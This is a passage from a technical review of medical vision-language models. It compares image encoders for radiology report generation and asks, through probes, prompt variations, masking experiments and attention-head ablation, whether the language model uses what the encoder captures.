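The mismatch more likely arises because the probe used one list of numbers summarising the whole image, while the language model received a separate list for each patch. DINOv2's patches may hold the information in a form that a small projector can't easily convert. Neither paper tests this explanation. A low report score therefore doesn't prove that an encoder failed to detect something.

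The probe results for single findings show more clearly where text helps. MRM, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of radiographs and reports, detected enlarged hearts better than RAD-DINO did (79.7% against 69.9%). RAD-DINO's developers suggest that reports describe large structures with clear borders well. RAD-DINO's biggest leads on VinDr-CXR were for pulmonary fibrosis (59.4% against 47.1%) and tuberculosis (66.3% against 59.3%), each of which appears in fewer than 1% of MIMIC-CXR reports. Part of this lead came from RAD-DINO's larger and more varied training set, because a version trained on about as many images as MRM only equalled MRM overall.

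The largest gap was for chest tubes in another collection, CANDID-PTX. The probe scored 90.8% with RAD-DINO, 58.2% with MRM, 46.4% with BiomedCLIP and 29.6% with the better of the two CLIP encoders. Image size contributes to this gap, but even a 224-pixel version of RAD-DINO did better than the contrastive encoders.

Training without text isn't enough to get this result. Part of RAD-DINO's training hides patches of the image and makes the network predict their features from the rest, which rewards attention to local texture. When the developers removed this part and trained a simple layer to outline chest tubes, the overlap with the true outlines fell from 63.0% to 41.3%, below the 48.1% for BioViL-T, which was trained on reports.

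### When reports are the better teacher

RAD-DINO's encoder swap suggests that training an encoder on text makes reports less accurate. Ilse and colleagues found the opposite for most findings when they used much more data. They continued training RAD-DINO and MedImageInsight, an encoder that learns from images paired with text, on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, with the same computing time for each. They then trained a MAIRA-2 model with each encoder and tested its reports on 40,000 studies.

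| Further training on 3.5 million images | Macro-F1, 14 findings | F1, misplaced lines and tubes |
|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight, with reports | 52.4% | 33.2% |
| MedImageInsight, with reports and tube labels | 52.3% | 37.2% |
| RAD-DINO, images only | 51.1% | 41.3% |

The report-trained encoder was slightly better on findings overall, but RAD-DINO was better on misplaced tubes, which reports often describe poorly. Adding labels that stated which tubes were present closed about half that gap. This supports the idea that an encoder learns less about things its training text omits, though the confidence intervals for MedImageInsight with and without the labels overlap.

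The two encoders also differ in design. MedImageInsight has four times as many parameters as RAD-DINO but passes only 289 tokens to the language model, compared with RAD-DINO's 1,369. Its coarser grid could make it harder to locate the tip of a tube.

All the macro-F1 scores in this study are within 2.3 points of each other, including those of the two encoders before the extra training (51.0% for MedImageInsight and 50.1% for RAD-DINO), a much narrower range than in RAD-DINO's swap. Both encoders had already been trained on medical images, and MAIRA-2's other inputs, such as the previous report, made it depend less on the encoder's description of one image.

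More data also brought diminishing returns. In a separate test on 19 kinds of finding and a "no finding" category, Ilse and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

score = a × (number of training images)ᵏ

with k = 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. A hundred times as many images would therefore multiply the score by about 1.06 and 1.02 respectively. Averages hide larger gains for some findings. MedImageInsight's score for rib fractures rose from 45.1% to 51.8%.

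### CT encoders

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, tested four encoders on chest CT by placing each in the same report-writing model, which used LLaMA-2-7B. They compared word overlap with F1 pooled over 18 diseases.

| Encoder | Training | BLEU-4 | F1, 18 diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreenRFM | Disease labels, then matching with reports | 0.325 | 23.4% |
| CLIP-style baseline | Matching with reports | 0.291 | 20.2% |
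| CT-CLIP | Matching with reports | 0.372 | 19.2% |
| GreenRFM before matching | Disease labels only | 0.332 | 15.9% |

CT-CLIP, the encoder used in CT-CHAT, produced the reports closest to the radiologists' wording but ranked third of the four encoders for diseases. In CT also, matching the wording does not guarantee correct findings. All four encoders had trained on CT scans, so the comparison tests training methods, not the effect of training on photographs.

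The last row resembles the puzzle with DINOv2. When trained only on disease labels, GreenRFM's encoder classified diseases well, with an AUC of 85.9%, but led to the least accurate reports. Matching its output to text seems to have made the information easier for the language model to use. Encoders don't always need this step, since RAD-DINO and RadJEPA were trained without text and still support good reports.

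Labels can leave out detail too. Li and colleagues searched for scans using 24 descriptions outside the label set. GreenRFM did better than the CLIP-style baseline on changes over time and on location, but worse on severity. None of its top five results for the severity searches were correct, compared with 25% for the baseline. Training on labels that record only whether a disease is present does little to make an encoder represent how severe it is. There were few searches, though, and GreenRFM did better on a broader test of visual attributes.

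Photograph training can still be a starting point for CT. In *Disease-Centric Vision-Language Pretraining with Hybrid Visual Encoding for 3D Computed Tomography*, Shi, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose encoders lose small lesions when developers adapt them to whole scans, and that networks built for 3D images can't reuse what general encoders have learned. They combined the two by feeding the output of a small 3D network (a ResNet-18) into SigLIP-2, a general image-text encoder, and training the combined model on CT.

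This model reached an AUC of 84.4% on CT-RATE without training a separate classifier for the test. GreenRFM reached 84.8% with a 3D ResNet-18 alone. Evidently, a model can do well on CT with or without SigLIP-2. The two models also differ in how they use labels and reports, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much SigLIP-2 contributed.

### Are current general-purpose models at a disadvantage?

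CLIP dates from 2021, and newer general-purpose models may have been trained on many more medical images. Khan and colleagues tested their four vision-language models with the original encoders and got macro-F1 scores of only 11.8% to 18.9%. But they label these only as "base" encoders, so the result is weak evidence about any particular one. The models' BLEU-4 scores were also lower with the original encoders than with any replacement, even DINOv2, so something besides the encoders' knowledge of radiographs may have lowered the scores.

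Lotfinia and colleagues' audit is more encouraging for general-purpose models, because Gemma-4-26B followed changes in the image about as well as the medical MedGemma-1.5-4B. But Gemma's much larger language model may have made up for a weaker encoder.

### Missed findings or invented ones?

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 patients have a finding. One model reports it correctly in 20 of them and falsely in 13 other patients. Another reports it correctly in 60 and falsely in 240 others. Both models have an F1 of 30%, so F1 alone doesn't show whether a model mostly misses the finding or mostly reports it when it is absent.

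A model can also score above zero without using the image. If a finding appears in 15% of reports and the model states it at random in 15% of its own, precision, recall and F1 are all 15%. The low scores with DINOv2 could therefore come from a model that relies largely on its language prior, but we can't tell from the scores whether it leaves findings out or adds them.

Khan and colleagues re-examined 200 cases whose reference reports mention a pleural effusion or a pneumothorax, looking for generated reports that ruled out both when at least one was present. This error appeared 33 times with RadJEPA and 37 times with RAD-DINO, a difference that could easily be chance. The better encoder did little to stop the language model from writing the stock sentence "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax".

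Some of these errors are debatable. In one printed example, the radiologist wrote "small left pleural effusion versus pleural thickening". The model reported thickening, one of the radiologist's two explanations, and ruled out the other.

The paper also gives examples of invented findings in RadJEPA's reports, including an enlarged heart and pulmonary edema in a patient whose reference report describes neither, and a medical device that the reference doesn't mention. Khan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate kinds of error, so they don't show how often each kind occurs or whether another encoder would have prevented these errors.

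## Does the language model use what the encoder sees?

When a report misses a pneumothorax, the encoder may have failed to capture the thin rim of air, or the language model may have received that information and written "no pneumothorax" anyway. Sharper images and better encoders can't correct the second kind of error. To correct it, developers need to change how they train or prompt the language model.

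| What happened to the finding | Encoder output | Projector output | Inside the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder failed to capture it | No | No | No |
| The projector lost it | Yes | No | No |
| The language model lost it while processing the tokens | Yes | Yes | In early layers only |
| The language model had it but wrote something else | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Whether a probe could detect the finding at each stage.*

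Information about a finding is lost if later stages can't recover it, and unused if it is still available when the model generates the report but doesn't affect what it writes. Either fault can cause the model to miss a finding or report one that isn't in the image.

### Probing every stage

A language model processes its tokens in layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer classifiers on these lists at every layer of the encoder, projector and language model in 14 medical models. These classifiers can pick up slightly more complicated patterns than a linear probe. The images were 780 breast ultrasounds, 746 CT pictures from preprints about COVID-19, and 5,856 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia.

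The classifiers did about as well after the projector as before it. Zhu and colleagues still list a loss of detail in the projector as one of their four causes of failure, though these results hardly support that. Inside the language model, the classifiers' accuracy sometimes fell sharply at the first layer and then recovered, sometimes stayed level, and sometimes declined gradually.

For two of the models, the paper also compares three ways of using labelled images. The table shows the results for MedGemma 1.5.

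| What the researchers trained | Breast ultrasound | COVID-19 CT | Children's chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the encoder's output | 86.0% | 81.3% | 69.9% |
| The whole model, to answer in words | 89.3% | 83.7% | 70.0% |
| The encoder itself, as a classifier | 93.3% | 89.1% | 85.2% |

*Accuracy.*

The whole model did at least as well as the small classifier applied to its encoder's output, so the language model failed to use little of the information that the classifier could extract. Training the encoder itself raised accuracy on the X-rays by 15 points. The X-rays therefore contained evidence of pneumonia that was not in the original encoder's output in a usable form.

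After training on the X-rays, the older MedGemma-4B had an accuracy of 70.5% and an F1 score of 80.9%. These figures imply that, out of every 100 test images, it correctly reported pneumonia in about 62 and correctly called only 8 normal. If 27% of the test images were normal, as in the whole collection, it wrongly reported pneumonia in about 70% of the healthy children. The odds formula predicts this result when a finding is common and the evidence is weak.

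### Reading the answer before the model writes it

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) looked for information that the language model holds but doesn't use in its answers. They trained a linear probe at each layer, on the last token of the prompt, using up to 1,000 labelled multiple-choice questions, and compared the probe's answers with the ones the model wrote. The model has combined the image with the question by that token, so any image information a probe finds there has passed through the projector.

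They also retrained the probe with a black picture in place of every image, and again with the images shuffled among the questions.

| | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, SLAKE | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's written answer | 69.9% | 68.1% | 76.6% | 69.6% |
| Probe, correct image | 82.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Probe, black picture | 67.2% | 68.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% |
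| Probe, shuffled images | 66.5% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 69.1% |

On SLAKE, the probe on Llama's internal numbers was 12.5 points more accurate than Llama's written answers. The probe reached 67.2% without the image, so most of its accuracy came from the questions and answer options. Adding the image raised its accuracy by about 15 points. Llama's written answers with the image were less than 3 points more accurate than the probe without it.

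The largest gap was on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, where Llama wrote the correct answer 59.8% of the time and the probe reached 86.2%. The table of controls doesn't include PathVQA, so it is unknown how much of that 26-point gap comes from the image.

Some information seems to be lost when the model picks an answer letter. The accuracy of the small model InternVL3-1B differed by 10.5 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, while the probe's accuracy differed by 2.1. In other cases, the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer. One model correctly described a lobulated, bluish mass, then labelled it a cartilage tumour and answered Yes, while the probe gave the correct answer, No.

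### Is it fair to compare a probe with a model?

A probe learns from labelled examples of the task, while a model that is only prompted does not. From these examples, the probe can learn how the dataset's questions are worded and which answers count as correct. The probe can therefore outperform the model even if the model uses everything it can extract from the image.

Whether a probe on the encoder outperforms the full model can depend on how many labelled examples the probe is trained on. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-4B to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and it was right 36.1% of the time. A linear probe on its encoder, MedSigLIP, scored 24.6% with one labelled example per class and 59.3% with eight, although the encoder's output was the same both times. The scores of the RAD-DINO probes that followed the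 label best in Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray audit may likewise depend on the number of labelled examples.

Training the model on the same data as the probe makes the comparison fairer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained two models on each benchmark's full training set and the probe on only 1,000 of the same examples. The probe still led by 84.7% to 79.5% on SLAKE and by 70.3% to 59.5% on VQA-RAD, but the gap on PathVQA disappeared. Much of the large PathVQA gap therefore probably came from the probe's training and not from information that the model had ignored.

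The VQA-RAD result is hard to interpret. Most of the untrained models in the paper scored higher than 59.5%, so the training may have gone badly. The 5-point gap on SLAKE is better evidence of unused information, but as Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge, a successful probe doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the information the probe detects.

Zhu and colleagues found no such gap for MedGemma 1.5, possibly because they tested harder questions. The MedProb probe helped most with simple visual questions, such as which organ or type of scan an image shows, while the ultrasound, CT and X-ray tests all asked for a diagnosis. Models may fail to use some of the easy information and also lack the finer detail needed for a diagnosis.

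### The same X-rays, differently worded questions

Another way around the objection is to use no labelled examples and change only the prompt. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, compared LLaVA with LLaVA-Med and Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B. The models had to identify brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in skin images and invasive breast cancer in pathology images. Each of the four tasks had 50 images with the disease, 50 without, and six wordings of the question.

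Medical training improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others. For brain tumours, the medically trained MedGemma had an average F1 of 83%, compared with 70% for Gemma, but the medically trained LLaVA-Med had an average of 25%, compared with 66% for LLaVA. On the skin and pathology images, most models did no better than chance.

MedGemma's pneumonia results depended heavily on the order of the answer options. When the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia", it gave the right answer for 56% of the X-rays, with an F1 of 21%. With the options reversed, it was right for 75%, with an F1 of 67%. These figures imply that it found 6 of the 50 pneumonias with the first order and 25 with the second, with no false positives either time. The evidence for those 25 had reached the language model, so in many of the 44 cases missed with the first order, the language model had the evidence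 but didn't use it.

LLaVA-Med's answer changed with the wording of the question but was the same for every X-ray. With the lettered options, it missed all 50 pneumonias. With the other four wordings, it reported pneumonia or an abnormality in all 100 patients, including the 50 healthy ones. Neither result shows whether its encoder had captured the disease.

McLaughlin and colleagues also had each model describe the images freely and gave only the descriptions to GPT-5.1, which decided whether the disease was present. For pneumonia, this raised the average F1 from about 54% to 65% for Gemma and from 59% to 64% for MedGemma. Gemma had refused to answer 84% of the time when asked directly about pneumonia. Refusals counted as errors, so part of its gain came from avoiding them. On the pathology images, the descriptions were no more useful than the direct answers.

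To check the encoders, the researchers calculated a silhouette score. For each image, a is its average distance from images of the same class and b its average distance from images of the other class:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means the classes form separate groups, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The averages were 0.10 for brain tumours and 0.026 for chest X-rays. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the models have both weak visual representations and weak reasoning.

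A score near zero is weak evidence of lost information, though. Two X-rays differ in body size, position and exposure, and these differences can account for most of the distance between their encodings even if the encoder has captured pneumonia in a few of its numbers. MedGemma's 25 correct diagnoses without a false alarm suggest that its encoder had captured at least some of the information about pneumonia.

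### An encoder against its own model

Wang and colleagues removed the labels from both sides of the comparison. MedSigLIP learned to match images with text, so it can classify a skin image by choosing the disease name that fits best. MedGemma-4B received the same image and the same names and had to pick one. In a separate test, the researchers asked MedGemma to describe the visible features before picking a name.

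| Skin image collection | MedSigLIP alone | MedGemma, direct answer | MedGemma, description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 24.2% | 16.5% | 31.0% |
| eSkinHealth | 26.5% | 13.4% | 29.8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 28.4% | 16.7% | 24.8% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 55.4% | 46.9% | 62.3% |

*Accuracy without labelled examples.*

The encoder alone beat MedGemma's direct answers by an average of 10.3 points. This gap alone doesn't show whether the projector or the language model was at fault. But with the same image and model, asking for a description raised accuracy on all four collections, and above the encoder's on three (last column). The language model had therefore received enough information to reach this accuracy, but failed to use some of it when answering directly.

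Three other models improved on both collections that Wang and colleagues tried, but some gains were small, with a range of 0.5 to 17.6 points.

Missing knowledge also explains part of the gap. Adding a short description of how each disease looks raised MedGemma's accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k from 16.7% to 24.0%. General dermatology text of the same length had no effect, and attaching the descriptions to the wrong diseases lowered accuracy to 12.7%. MedGemma apparently detected some features of the lesions but did not connect them to a disease name.

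### Diagnosing a lesion that nobody can see

Wang and colleagues then covered the main lesion in 200 images. MedGemma should have declined to diagnose these, but it diagnosed 88% of them, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. These findings were clearly invented, since the lesion was hidden. The model also diagnosed basal cell carcinoma in an uncovered image of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, citing a "pearly or waxy" surface that the image didn't show.

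When the prompt asked for a description first, MedGemma declined to diagnose 72% of masked images, up from 12%. Greater caution alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because the same prompt made its diagnoses of ordinary images more accurate. MedGemma still diagnosed more than a quarter of the hidden lesions.

### Can attention show what the model used?

A language model moves information between tokens through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and for every new word, each head gives all the tokens it can reach a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is

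output = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + …

where a is the weight of a token and x is a list of numbers calculated from it. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the weight went to visual tokens while MedGemma wrote about skin images. The share was 2.85% for direct answers and 3.98% when the model described the image first. They conclude that the model largely ignores the image when it answers directly.

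Their masking test supports that conclusion better than the attention figures do. A small weight can have a large effect if the numbers it multiplies are large. If visual tokens get 3% of the weight but their values average 20, they contribute 0.6, while text tokens with 97% of the weight and an average value of 0.5 contribute about 0.49. Words such as "red" and "scaly" probably also depend more on the image than a disease name does, so including a description in the response could raise the average even if the diagnosis depended on the image no more than before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that showing a causal effect would take further experiments.

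In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention and similar measurements point to the evidence behind an answer. They asked six models about findings that radiologists had marked with boxes. For each correct answer, RadEdit, an image-editing model, redrew the area inside the box without the finding. If this edit changed the answer but editing the rest of the image did not, the researchers concluded that the answer depended on the area inside the box.

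They then used these cases to test 11 existing methods of highlighting evidence. They scored each method by dividing the area shared by the highlighted region and the radiologist's box by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 100%. Maps from a single attention head, chosen for its results on separate images, averaged 14.0%. Adjusting the cutoff for highlighting raised this to 25.3%. Their own method, MedFocus, blacks out one anatomical region at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. It averaged 37.9%, but it has an advantage because it changes the image in much the same way as the benchmark does.

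An attention heat map can therefore mislead a doctor about why a model reported a finding. The selection of cases also shows that few correct answers met both conditions. Each percentage below is the published share of grounded answers divided by the share of all correct answers.

| Model | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 34% | 10% | 13% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 8% | 9% |
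| Gemma3-12B | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9% | 9% | 9% |

*Correct direct answers that depended on the marked area and not on the rest of the image.*

Every question asked about a finding that was present, so the correct answer was always Yes. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 4% of those answers met both conditions. If RadEdit removed a finding and the model still said Yes, the model's second answer reported a finding that was not in the image.

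The table can't show how often such inventions occur, because it also excludes answers that changed when RadEdit edited the rest of the image. Some of those answers may have been legitimately based on the image, for instance on signs of the disease outside the box. The models also received images of only 224 × 224 pixels.

### Switching off attention heads

Researchers can test whether an attention head matters by disabling it and checking whether the answer changes. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) used photographs of objects that three general-purpose models had counted correctly. They then asked the models to describe the objects but put a false number in the prompt, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. The models often repeated the number and described a flower that wasn't there.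 The correct count was available to them, so the prompt must have overridden it.

The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with an average value, which removes any information that head carried about the prompt. They found the heads whose removal most often restored the true number, then switched off the top three in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other two models. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

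| Model | All heads working | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% |

*Answers that repeated the false number.*

Turning off the selected heads raised the share of answers in which the models gave the true number from 31–46% to 71–78%, and hardly changed their ordinary counting. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different encoders but share a language model, and five of their ten most influential heads were the same. This suggests that the copying happens in the language model.

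The prompt had the most influence when the visual evidence was weak. The models usually corrected a false number in the prompt when the image showed two to four objects. With more than four, their counts were less certain, and they repeated the false number in as many as 80% to 90% of answers.

Rudman and colleagues found that the same heads also affect false statements about colour, but they tested no medical images. The closest medical equivalent would be a prompt that asks the model to describe an effusion the patient doesn't have, or an indication that mentions a suspected one. If a model tends to report effusions even when the prompt doesn't mention one, switching off these heads might not prevent the error, because there is no such word to copy.
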